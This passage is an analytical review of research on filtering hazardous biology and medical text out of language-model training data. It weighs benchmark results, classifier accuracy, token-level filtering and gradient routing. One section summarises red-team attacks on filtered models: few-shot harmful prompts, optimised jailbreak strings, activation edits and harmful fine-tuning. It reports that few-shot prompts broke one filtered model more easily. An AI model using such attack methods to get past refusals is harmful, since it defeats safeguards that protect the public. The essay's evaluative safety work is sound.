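Their figures show how much this might matter. Without seeing the questions, Llama 3.3 scored 54.7% on the full exam, or 696 correct answers. Subtracting the 405 leaves 291 correct answers among the remaining 868 questions, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. The weakly filtered model, which did see the questions, got 295 right, about as many as Llama 3.3.

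The comparison isn't quite fair, because Llama 3.3 has ten times as many parameters and is probably much better at exploiting clues. But it does suggest that 25% may be too low a starting point for this exam. If a skilled guesser could get 30% on the cleaned questions, the reduction for the weak filter would be

(42.97 − 33.99) ÷ (42.97 − 30) ≈ 69%

instead of 50%, and the figure for the strong filter would rise from 42% to 59%. Nobody knows the right starting point for a model of this size. A researcher could estimate it by giving the baseline and the filtered models the options without the questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the larger models.

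A failed experiment in the same paper also suggests that scores can rise without any gain in real knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers to contain false information, then mixed the results into the annealing text of a filtered model. They expected this to lower the model's scores on hazardous questions further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the model more familiar with biological language in general, which helped it exploit clues in the tests. Some correct facts may also have survived the rewriting. If familiarity with the language did raise the scores, a filtered model's above-chance score could partly reflect familiarity with biological vocabulary.

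The 35% to 50% reductions on the multiple-choice test probably understate how much hazardous knowledge the filters removed, because part of every model's score comes from clues that filtering leaves in place. The cloze reductions of 84% to 105% may overstate it, because that test can miss knowledge a model has. The true figure plausibly lies between the two, and these tests can't narrow it down much further.

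### Why the baseline has three different scores

*Deep Ignorance* gives three multiple-choice scores for the baseline: 42.97% in the comparison of filters, 43.20% in the breakdown by question type and 43.55% in the experiment on exam practice. These correspond to 373, 375 and 378 correct answers out of 868.

The gap between 373 and 375 is probably harmless. When a model assigns two letters almost equal probability, small rounding differences in the hardware can change which one is more probable, so a few answers may change when the same model is scored twice.

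The score of 43.55% seems to have a different cause. The baseline's score on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, also differs between the two experiments. It was 51.87% in the exam-practice experiment but 47.08% in the comparison of filters, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by rounding. A change in the scoring method should have affected the weakly filtered model too, but its two LAMBADA scores are almost identical, at 54.10% and 54.05%. The most likely explanation is that the researchers used a different saved copy of the baseline in the exam-practice experiment, perhaps from another point in training.

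The weak filter reduces the above-chance score by 50%, 51% or 52%, depending on the baseline score used. The strong filter's reduction varies more, from 42% in the comparison of filters to 47% in the breakdown by question type, mostly because the filtered model's score differs by six correct answers between the two.

The strong filter's score on the full exam also seems slightly wrong. Its model answered 199 shortcut questions and 301 others correctly, or 500 out of 1,273 (39.28%), but the paper and its 2026 conference version both print 39.91%. The totals for the baseline and the weak filter match their question counts. Correcting the score raises the strong filter's reduction on the full exam from 46% to 49%.

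These discrepancies don't undermine the main finding, but they are as large as some of the differences between filters. Outsiders can check them because O'Brien and colleagues have released the models and both sets of questions. Each multiple-choice question has labels for its topic and for whether it probably contains a shortcut. A single overall percentage can hide a large loss in one topic and almost none in another. Rescoring all the models in one session, topic by topic, would show which topics the filters affected.

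## Measuring what filtering costs

A successful filter also has to leave the model as good at everything else as it would have been without filtering. Filtering could reduce the model's general ability, weaken its knowledge of the sciences next to the forget domain, or make it harder for the developer to train the model later to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have measured the effect on general ability much more thoroughly than the other two effects.

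### General ability

In the abstract of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". They tested this with MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage.

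| Filter | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.92% | 76.44% | 47.08% | 55.75% | 56.05% |
| Strong | 43.21% | 75.73% | 47.29% | 55.90% | 55.53% |
| Weak | 44.82% | 76.88% | 54.05% | 55.78% | 57.88% |
| Keywords, then classifier, in both stages | 43.91% | 78.35% | 51.81% | 55.41% | 57.37% |
| Keywords, then classifier, in pretraining; keywords alone in annealing | 43.16% | 77.20% | 48.86% | 55.67% | 56.22% |

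The weakly filtered model averaged 1.8 points higher than the baseline, but nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, where it scored seven points higher. Without LAMBADA, the two models average 59.2% and 59.0%.

Removing virology papers is unlikely to make a model better at predicting the last word of a passage. The strong and weak filters removed the same documents from pretraining, yet the strongly filtered model did no better on LAMBADA than the baseline, so the difference probably arose during annealing. The difference is too large to come from the choice of test passages, because LAMBADA has about 5,000 of them, which gives each score a random error of roughly 0.7 points.

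After O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both models on multiple-choice questions, the baseline scored 61.58% on LAMBADA and the weakly filtered model 61.73%. This brief training on a different task added eight to ten points and closed the gap between the models. LAMBADA scores seem to depend heavily on what a model was trained on last, regardless of what the filter removed.

A reader who attributes the seven-point rise to such accidents needs further evidence before blaming filtering for a one-point fall on another benchmark. Some benchmarks are less erratic, though. On HellaSwag, all five models scored within half a point of one another.

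MMLU matters most here because it is the only one of the four that tests academic knowledge. All four filtered models scored below the baseline on it, by between 0.1 and 1.8 points. The strong filter's fall of 1.71 points amounts to

1.71 ÷ (44.92 − 25) ≈ 9%

of the baseline's score above chance. For the weak filter, the figure is 0.5%.

Two findings suggest that the strong filter's loss is real. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a random error of only about 0.4 points. The other model annealed on text filtered by keywords alone also lost almost the same amount, 1.76 points, even though its pretraining filter was different. But the baseline scored 45.70% in the exam-practice experiment, 0.8 points higher than in the table. If an unfiltered model's score can change that much between experiments, a difference of 1.7 points between two single training runs is at most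 weak evidence of a real loss.

If the loss is real, it isn't confined to biology. O'Brien and colleagues class four of MMLU's 57 subjects as biology. If every subject counted equally, scores in those four would have to fall by an average of 24 points to lower the total by 1.7 points. A drop that large from the baseline's overall score of 45% would put them below chance. The other affected subjects might include nutrition or clinical medicine, which draw on the same kinds of papers.

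O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that filtering by keywords alone lowers the four-benchmark average by less than one percentage point. This result depends on which baseline scores they use. With the scores from the exam-practice experiment, the baseline averages 57.3%, which increases the strong filter's loss from 0.5 points to 1.8 and reduces the weak filter's gain from 1.8 points to 0.5.

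"No observed degradation" is accurate for the weak filter but slightly too favorable for the strong one. The strong filter did reduce hazardous knowledge far more than general knowledge. With it, the model lost 42% of its above-chance score on the hazardous multiple-choice questions, compared with 9% to 12% on MMLU, depending on the baseline.

At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues also found little general damage. They measured accuracy on MMLU and in mathematics, and perplexity on prose and computer code. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. They converted every result into a relative score, on which 1 means that filtering changed nothing. For prose and code,

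relative score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering ÷ perplexity without filtering)

so a rise in perplexity from 10 to 10.2 gives a score of 0.98. At the threshold they chose, no score fell significantly. Filtering didn't seem to hurt MMLU, prose or code at other thresholds either, and the mathematics results were too noisy to show a cost one way or the other.

These scores aren't comparable with those from multiple-choice tests. On prose, 0.67 would mean that perplexity had risen by a third, and because perplexity has no equivalent of a guessing score, nobody can convert that rise into a share of knowledge lost. Chen and colleagues also graph only relative scores for these results, not the baseline's accuracy or perplexity, so it is hard to judge how much ability filtering could have removed.

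### Neighbouring science

When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, scores fell mainly on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, as expected. They therefore compared candidate filters by how much each lowered the score on hazardous knowledge for a given loss in those two sciences. At their final threshold, the loss was not significant.

The small size of the test weakens that finding. MMLU has about 750 questions in high-school and college chemistry and biology. If a model scores around 35% on them, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 2.4 points. A drop of 2.9 points, which Chen and colleagues count as a success on the hazardous questions, would not be statistically significant here. The error in the difference is probably somewhat smaller because both models answer the same questions, but a moderate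 loss could still go undetected.

Chen and colleagues' filter may also preserve knowledge of the science in MMLU better than knowledge of science in general. To compare classifiers, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer MMLU's chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless examples, and had a version of the model without refusal training answer WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. A classifier therefore did well if it could tell the two exams' subject matter apart. The researchers then used the same two exams to measure how much harmful and harmless knowledge remained after filtering. A test of toxicology or industrial chemistry, written without reference to MMLU, would give a more independent estimate of how much harmless knowledge filtering removes.

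O'Brien and colleagues plot MMLU scores separately for school and college biology questions and for non-biology subjects, and they describe the effects of filtering on general capabilities as minor. The biology part has only about 450 questions, so each score on it has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±4.6 points. These scores could show a collapse in school biology, but a loss of two or three points would be indistinguishable from noise.

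They also left virology and medical genetics out of both parts of their MMLU split because the two subjects overlap with the hazardous questions. This makes sense for separating hazardous knowledge from the rest, but medical students study both subjects, and neither score would reflect a decline in them.

One of the six topics in the WMDP benchmark is research on viral vectors. When a filtered model does worse on those questions, the experimenters count the drop as a reduction in hazardous knowledge, although a gene therapist would have found that knowledge useful. No benchmark can separate the benefit of filtering from the harm when both come from removing the same facts.

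The documents that the filter removed give a better idea of what biomedical researchers might lose. O'Brien and colleagues printed a few random examples that the weak filter had removed from the annealing text:

- a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel
- a study of small gene-regulating molecules in the blood cells of hepatitis B patients
- a report on how immune cells attack transplanted lungs
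- an encyclopaedia article on combining antibiotics to treat resistant infections

The weak filter removed about 4.4 million of the 89 million annealing documents, and the strong filter removed about 8.3 million. O'Brien and colleagues found that most removals came from the collection of academic papers, and they describe the removed papers as commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. If even half of the strong filter's removals came from that collection, the filter removed more than one in eight of its 31 million papers.

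School and college exams barely cover this material. A filtered model could fail every question about gene regulation in hepatitis B and still match the unfiltered model's MMLU score. The baseline model is also too weak to show what a research assistant might lose. By the guessing formula used earlier for hazardous questions, its MMLU score of 44.92% corresponds to answering about 27% of the questions without guessing. It would be little use to a laboratory with or without the removed papers. A much larger model might use those papers to interpret an odd result or suggest a better control, and filtering could remove that ability without changing its benchmark scores.

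O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks miss. They expect more precise filters to help, and consider this an engineering problem that developers can solve. This view seems right for the Crohn's disease review, which a better classifier would probably keep. It is less convincing for the viral vectors, because even a perfectly accurate classifier couldn't remove the dangerous information without losing useful information too.

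A more direct test of this loss would start from the removed documents. Biologists could pick out the harmless ones, write questions about them, and compare the filtered model's answers with the baseline's. Measuring help with actual research would require a larger study, such as one where scientists work with both models without knowing which is which. That study would be informative only if the baseline were good enough to help them.

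Developers could also limit the loss of capability by giving different users different models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, suggests that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Rathi and Radford found that filtering only the data used later in training was much less effective than filtering all of it. They infer that a developer could add the missing subject to a filtered model by further training at reasonable cost, so the company might not have to pretrain twice. Only companies that keep their models' parameters private can restrict access this way.

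### Training a filtered model to refuse

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may invent answers instead of declining to discuss it. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from their models' training data, then trained the models to chat. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one of the filtered models gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Most developers would prefer a refusal to an invented answer. On hazardous subjects, refusals would also provide a second defence where the filter had missed some of the knowledge.

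Filtering might make refusals harder to teach, because a model that has read nothing about a danger may be bad at recognising the requests it should refuse. Some evidence for this comes from research on toxic and otherwise harmful text. In 2025, Maini and colleagues, and separately the Li group that studied toxicity, filtered such text out of pretraining and then gave the models safety training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate through their prompts than unfiltered models with safety training, and both suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. Rathi and Radford describe related findings by the same Li group and by Longpre and colleagues in 2024, whose models became worse at identifying toxic text as its share of their training data fell.

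O'Brien and colleagues followed this up by attacking two of Maini's models themselves. Both had 1.7 billion parameters and had already been through fine-tuning to follow instructions, but only one had trained on filtered text. The researchers tried several attacks:

- few-shot prompts, which show the model examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before making a new request
- strings of characters that a search algorithm had optimised to break down refusals
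- direct changes to the models' internal activations
- fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests and answers, repeated five times

Each model then received 250 new harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded the responses. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, but much more vulnerable to few-shot prompts. Both models resisted the optimised strings and the changes to activations fairly well.

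GPT-4o graded responses to the few-shot attacks on how correct and specific they were, as well as on whether the model refused. If filtering had removed useful knowledge as well as harmful language, the filtered model's answers should have lost marks for accuracy. The attacks still did better against it, so it was probably more willing to comply. But this result comes from a single pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that it would hold for large ones.

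Rathi and Radford tested refusals directly, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They used four models, each with 1.8 billion parameters. One had trained on unfiltered text and another on text with whole medical documents removed. The other two had trained with token filtering, which acts on individual words and word pieces. For one, the researchers used removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder so the model never reads it. For the other, they used loss masking, which leaves the medical tokens in place but doesn't train the model to predict them.

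They then fine-tuned all four models on a mixture of two question sets, HealthSearchQA and Alpaca. HealthSearchQA consists of medical questions that people commonly search for, and the models learned to refuse these in one sentence. Alpaca consists of general requests without medical content, and the models learned to answer these normally. A model that generalized correctly from this training would refuse new medical questions and answer new non-medical ones.

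| Model | New medical questions | New ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline refusal rate | Baseline refusal rate |
| Token removal | About twice as many refusals as the baseline | No notable increase in refusals |
| Loss masking | Slightly fewer refusals than the baseline | Almost no refusals |
| Document filtering | Refused only slightly more often than on ordinary requests | Frequent refusals |

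Token removal therefore made refusals easier to teach, the opposite of what the toxicity studies would suggest. Rathi and Radford explain this by the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text. Toxic sentences mostly consist of ordinary words, so to recognise them a model has to understand how the words work together. A model that has never read medical words can use a cruder rule and refuse whenever a question contains something unfamiliar. The loss masking result fits this explanation, because that model gained no advantage and had read medical words many times, though it had never learned to produce them.

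Another of their experiments supports this. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the subject of a text from each model's internal activations. Probes on the filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as probes on the baseline. But probes on small models trained with token filtering were much worse than those on the baseline at telling neurology from infectious disease. If everything medical is equally unfamiliar to a model, the model has little basis for telling one branch of medicine from another.

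This would limit how precisely a developer could control a filtered model. Suppose a company wanted its model to explain how flu spreads but refuse questions about making it spread faster. If the filter had removed both subjects, refusal training might only teach the model to refuse both. Rathi and Radford similarly conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects.

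The explanation only partly fits document filtering, which leaves scattered medical words in the documents it keeps. Those words would blur the line between familiar and unfamiliar text. This could explain why document filtering did worse than token removal, but not why it did worse than no filtering at all. The form of the refusal may partly explain the failure. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the baseline on medical ones.

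A refusal rate can't exceed 100%, so if the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the baseline, the baseline can have refused at most about half of the medical questions. Longer or better refusal training might have brought both models close to 100%. The experiment shows that token removal made refusals easier to learn from a fixed amount of training, but not whether the filtered model would still do better after the more extensive training that commercial models receive. Rathi and Radford repeated the refusal training with three random seeds, which accounts for chance variation in that stage but not in pretraining.

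Rathi and Radford counted refusals of plainly worded questions but didn't try to break those refusals. The toxicity studies did attack their filtered models and found them weaker under attack. These results don't conflict, because a model could learn to refuse faster and still be easier to break with a clever prompt. Attacking Rathi and Radford's four models with few-shot prompts would show whether token removal helps with both learning to refuse and resisting attacks.

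Neither main experiment on weapons-related knowledge fills this gap. O'Brien and colleagues used models without chat or refusal training, and Chen and colleagues report no refusal training either. O'Brien's group added circuit breaking to its filtered models, with good results, but circuit breaking doesn't teach a model to recognise and decline a request. Both groups removed whole documents, a method that did badly in Rathi and Radford's main refusal test.

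### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results may be mixed because filtering affects a model's knowledge differently from its tendencies, which they call propensities. Knowledge here means precise facts, such as the effect of a particular mutation, which a model can't work out without the few documents that contain them. Propensities are habits that need no specialised information, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model can still learn to be insulting after filtering, because the remaining training data includes the necessary words and examples of people arguing.

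On this view, filtering can provide lasting protection against unwanted knowledge but not unwanted tendencies. The suggestion that models need some exposure to bad material to behave well would apply only to tendencies.

The evidence fits this hypothesis, but so far it comes from very different experiments. O'Brien's group removed biology text from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters and no safety training, and tested them mainly with exam questions. Maini's group removed toxic and harmful text from the training data of much smaller models, gave them safety training, and tested whether they would comply with harmful requests. The results might differ because of the kind of text removed, or because of model size, safety training or the type of test. O'Brien's attacks on Maini's models confirm that filtering toxic text didn't protect those models well, but they can't show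 that filtering biology would have worked better under the same conditions.

A fairer test would pretrain four models of the same size on different versions of one corpus. The first version would be unfiltered, the second would lack hazardous biology, the third would lack toxic text, and the fourth would lack both. All four models would then receive the same refusal training and face the same attacks. Researchers would need to score knowledge and willingness separately, because a single score can't distinguish a model that refuses from one that complies but gets the facts wrong. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, removing hazardous biology should make the model's answers about biology less accurate without making it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Removing toxic text should give little lasting protection against toxicity and might weaken refusals.

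That experiment would still leave one ambiguity, because the facts in O'Brien's hypothesis are rare as well as precise, while toxic language is common as well as vague. Filtering may work on hazardous biology simply because so few documents contain it. To test this, researchers could filter out a fact that appears on millions of web pages and, separately, a writing habit that appears in only a few thousand documents. If the fact survived filtering and the habit disappeared, rarity would matter more than the difference between knowledge and tendencies.

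Other researchers could do part of this without new pretraining, because O'Brien and colleagues released their models. They could train the unfiltered baseline and the filtered versions to refuse hazardous biology questions and answer ordinary ones. They could then count how often each model refused ordinary questions, and test whether few-shot prompts overcame the filtered models' refusals more easily than the baseline's.

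## Choosing what to remove and living with labelling errors

At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues compared three filters, and the one that included their most accurate classifier did worst. A model trained on the data that filter kept scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained on the unfiltered data.

The researchers had first tested several kinds of classifier. One of those that used the least compute counted names from a list of hazardous terms. Another flagged a document if a language model specialised in weapons text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. The two most accurate classifiers judged text against a written description of harmful content. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the description, and the other was a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

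They ranked the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall, but its very low precision gives it a low F1. The prompted classifier had an F1 of 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94.

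Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so all three filters used the fine-tuned classifier to scan the text. One filter used only that classifier. Another also flagged documents that contained names from the list, which brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of them. The third, the one that slightly raised hazardous knowledge, added the prompted classifier as a second step, presumably to recheck what the fine-tuned classifier had flagged.

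Chen and colleagues blame the synthetic documents they used to rank the classifiers, since real web pages look different. They also suggest that harm is too subtle to define in a prompt, but that a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples.

This explains why the two-step filter might have removed the wrong documents, but not why hazardous knowledge rose, since removing the wrong documents should leave it about the same. The rise may be due to chance, or some of the text that replaced the removed documents may have taught the model relevant biology.

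F1 also depends on how common harmful documents are in the test set. Suppose a classifier catches 96% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. If half the test documents are harmful, its F1 is 0.96. In a corpus where one document in a thousand is harmful, the same classifier flags about 42 harmless documents for every harmful one it catches, and its F1 falls to about 0.05. Chen and colleagues read some of the real documents that their filter had flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This checks the filter's precision, but it can't show how many harmful documents the filter missed.

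### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a long, otherwise harmless article contains one hazardous paragraph, a document filter like Chen's or O'Brien's must either remove the whole article or keep the paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested whether removing only the flagged tokens works better.

In one study, researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while keeping biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Even the largest models had done poorly on medical exams when trained on a more general collection, which would have left little medical ability for a filter to remove.

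The researchers had to separate medicine from biology. They counted everything clinical as medicine, plus virology, immunology, human physiology and medical genetics, but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. They based this boundary mostly on the topics in the exams they later used to test the models, so the filter, like O'Brien's keyword list, fits those exams unusually closely.

They also needed to label every token, so they used an existing sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They picked out 600 medical features and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600 even weakly, so that it could cover a whole phrase such as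 "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

Rathi and Radford used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier on top of a model with 224 million parameters, because running one with 9 billion over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute. The smaller model reads text in both directions, since the words on either side of "virus" determine whether it belongs to medicine or computing. The classifier's F1 was 0.894 on web pages from the training collection. ModernBERT-Large, the general-purpose model that O'Brien and colleagues had used for their filter, scored 0.812 on the same task despite being nearly twice as large.

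Rathi and Radford then applied either loss masking or removal to the flagged tokens. Both change the loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce:

loss = −[m₁ × log p₁ + m₂ × log p₂ + … + mₙ × log pₙ]

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens, each based on the tokens before it. In ordinary training every m is 1. Loss masking sets m to 0 for medical tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict them. In the sentence "The sailor caught malaria and went home", "malaria" is masked, but the model still takes it as input while learning to predict "and went home", and might pick up some of its meaning that way.

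Removal also sets m to 0, and in addition replaces "malaria" with a placeholder. The model never sees the word, so it can't learn anything about it, but it has to learn from sentences with missing words.

### Comparing the two methods at one model size

Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with 521 million parameters and varied how much they filtered, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. They did this because, with only one pair of filters, one might have been stricter than the other. They measured each model's loss on medical papers and on biology papers. When token filtering and document filtering raised loss on medical papers by the same amount, token filtering consistently raised loss on biology papers less.

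The composition of the web pages helps explain this. Only about 23% of them contained no medical tokens, so a document filter must either leave some medical passages in or remove most of the corpus. The document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so removing the pages also discarded an equal amount of non-medical text.

The document classifier had a higher F1 at sorting documents (0.941) than the token classifier had at sorting tokens (0.894), but even a correctly kept document can contain stray medical sentences. F1 was more useful for comparing token classifiers with one another. When Rathi and Radford used several token classifiers to remove exactly 20% of tokens each, the more accurate ones generally made better filters. They measured accuracy on real web pages, which fits Chen's suspicion that synthetic test documents were part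 of the problem at Anthropic.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss on medical text is a slightly unfair measure, because loss masking acts directly on it. A model could be bad at producing medical words and still understand them. To check for this, they gave exams to their largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned these models on 122,000 questions from standard multiple-choice sets. This raised accuracy on similar new questions from 23% to 66%, so the filtered models were unlikely to fail the exams just because they couldn't handle the format.

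The document-filtered model and the token-filtered models all scored around chance on two medical exams, one of Indian medical entrance questions and the other of clinical questions from the American licensing exam. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the American questions and on the medical parts of MMLU, so token filtering seems to have removed somewhat more medical knowledge. A cloze test gave similar results.

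The paper is inconsistent about biology. Its main text reports no noticeable loss in any subject the filter was meant to keep, but a figure caption reports that token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. A slight loss would be unsurprising because biology is so close to medicine, the subject being filtered out. Scores in subjects further from medicine didn't fall.

### Answers in the models' own words

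Rathi and Radford also trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat, asked them common health questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Token filtering made the answers much worse, but the paper gives two different sets of figures:

| Where the figure appears | Correctness | Relevance and coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 10 times lower | 4 times lower |
| Figure caption | Up to 20 times lower | 3 times lower |

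The version dated February 2026 still contains both. The caption's figure for relevance and coherence is lower than the main text's, but it should be higher if the words "up to" mean that the caption describes the worse of the two token-filtered models. The disagreement over correctness may be smaller than it looks. If the baseline had answered 40% of questions correctly, a tenfold drop would leave 4% and a twentyfold drop 2%.

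Document filtering did less damage, as some of the sample answers show. Asked how to treat a blood clot in an artery, the document-filtered model correctly suggested anticoagulants, along with vaguer advice, while the model trained with loss masking described the clot as an infection. But document filtering left large gaps too. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models answered as if "cold" meant low temperature, and the document-filtered one wrote that a cold typically occurs below 40°F.

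On ordinary requests, the filtered models did about as well as the baseline, with at most a very slight decline.

These are strong results for medicine, and the advantage of token filtering over document filtering grew with model size. However, medicine may be unusually easy to filter token by token because so much of its vocabulary is specialized. A dangerous laboratory procedure can be described almost entirely in words that also appear in descriptions of harmless ones. The classifier uses context, but Rathi and Radford didn't test it on a subject where it would have to rely almost entirely on context. They also acknowledge that a classifier trained to find medical knowledge may miss text that improves a model's medical ability without looking medical.

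### What wrong labels do

To find out how much labelling errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of their best classifier's labels from medical to non-medical or the reverse, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data.

The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping can also correct a mistake, so if the classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, the final error rate is

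error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With a = 0.89 and r = 0.1, this comes to about 19%.

They measured the damage by the effective-compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's performance in the forget domain. A slowdown of 100 means that an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute would be just as good at medicine. As errors increased, the slowdown fell along a power law, in which each doubling of the error rate, whether from 11% to 22% or from 22% to 44%, divides the slowdown by the same factor. An extra percentage point of error therefore does more harm to an accurate filter than to one that already makes many errors.

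The same curve suggests that reducing errors below 11% would help a lot, but the experiment didn't test rates that low. Its errors were also random, unlike a real classifier's. Flipping labels at random lets through a little of every medical topic, but a classifier's misses may cluster in one kind of source, which could leave one topic almost intact even when the overall error rate is low. For weapons knowledge, leaving one topic intact could matter more than letting through a little of every topic.

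Errors in the examples used to train the classifier seem to matter less. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences, then gave every token the label of the passage it came from. This mislabels many tokens, but classifiers trained on these labels made only slightly worse filters. The gap widened as the models grew.

In another test, a weak classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model labelled the training data for a stronger one. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at labelling tokens, but not at labelling documents. A token classifier can apparently average out many of the mistakes in its training labels. This is encouraging for weapons-related subjects, where Rathi and Radford expect that autoencoders built on small models may lack the features needed for detailed labels.

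### Removing too much on purpose

A developer with a mediocre classifier can lower its threshold so that it flags anything even faintly suspicious. This raises recall at the expense of precision, but it can still work because the filter then removes nearly all of the forget domain and only part of the remaining data.

Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, of which 15 billion are medical. The rates in this example are invented:

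| | Cautious filter | Aggressive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens caught | 85% | 99% |
| Other tokens removed by mistake | 2% | 35% |
| Medical tokens left | 2.25 billion | 0.15 billion |
| Other tokens left | 83.3 billion | 55.3 billion |

The aggressive filter leaves one-fifteenth as much medical text as the cautious filter, and about two-thirds as much other text. A large enough model may be able to learn the other subjects well from what remains.

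Rathi and Radford varied the threshold for loss masking in models of up to 521 million parameters. Given enough compute, more aggressive filtering came closer to the ideal of a model that is bad at medicine and good at everything else. But at any given model size, it also lowered performance in medicine and everything else. A developer has to pay for a larger model to recover that performance, and may not be able to if it is already short of good training text.

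O'Brien and colleagues made a similar choice when they removed any document with even one chunk that scored just above 1%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that their classifier had 44% precision and 98% recall. More than half of what it flagged was harmless, and its F1 works out at only 0.61, yet models trained on the data it filtered lost much of their hazardous knowledge. Chen's classifier had an F1 of 0.94 and removed a third of such knowledge. The two F1 scores come from different test sets and aren't directly comparable, but they are another reason not to choose a filter by F1 alone.

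Lowering the threshold helps only with documents that the classifier scores as at least slightly suspicious. If it gives a dangerous document a very low score, catching that document would require a threshold so low that the filter would remove most of the corpus.

### Confining knowledge instead of withholding it

When the classifier misses a hazardous document, the model trains on it like any other, and filtering cannot correct this. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that tries to deal with this problem by controlling where in the model the knowledge goes.

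Training adjusts a model's parameters using a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these changes depending on the text, so that passages labelled hazardous mainly affect one chosen group of parameters. The developer deletes that group after training.

Deleting parameters would achieve no more than filtering if it removed only what the model had learned from labelled text. Cloud and colleagues argue that it removes more, through an effect they call absorption:

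1. The chosen parameters learn to predict hazardous text from the labelled examples.
2. They stay active when the model reads an unlabelled hazardous passage, so they help to predict that too.
3. The prediction error is then small, and the rest of the model has little reason to learn the same thing.

They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget domain was all stories containing a word such as "forest" or "tree", about a fifth of the total. They labelled only some of these stories and treated the rest as ordinary text, as a filter with imperfect recall would. Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more knowledge of forest stories than filtering did, across at least five training runs per setting. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method when the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories.

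Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text it was applied to. A rival method, which gave labelled forest stories a separate section of the model, failed unless every forest story was labelled. This fits the absorption explanation, because only one section was active at a time, so the forest section couldn't help with unlabelled forest stories and the ordinary section had to learn them.

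Cloud and colleagues then tried a subject closer to weapons, using a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed just 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "genome" and "PCR". Deleting the chosen parameters raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it had damaged the whole model. After brief training on ordinary text to repair the model, and on two of the hazardous papers to see how easily the knowledge returned, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the hazardous papers but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The effect was nearly as large when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement, so the method had affected more than those words. They didn't train a filtered model of this size, so the result can't show whether gradient routing beats filtering on virology.

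### A second version, tested against filters

Shilov and colleagues, a group that included Cloud, developed a version that they call selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of every layer for the forget domain, and treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved parameters.
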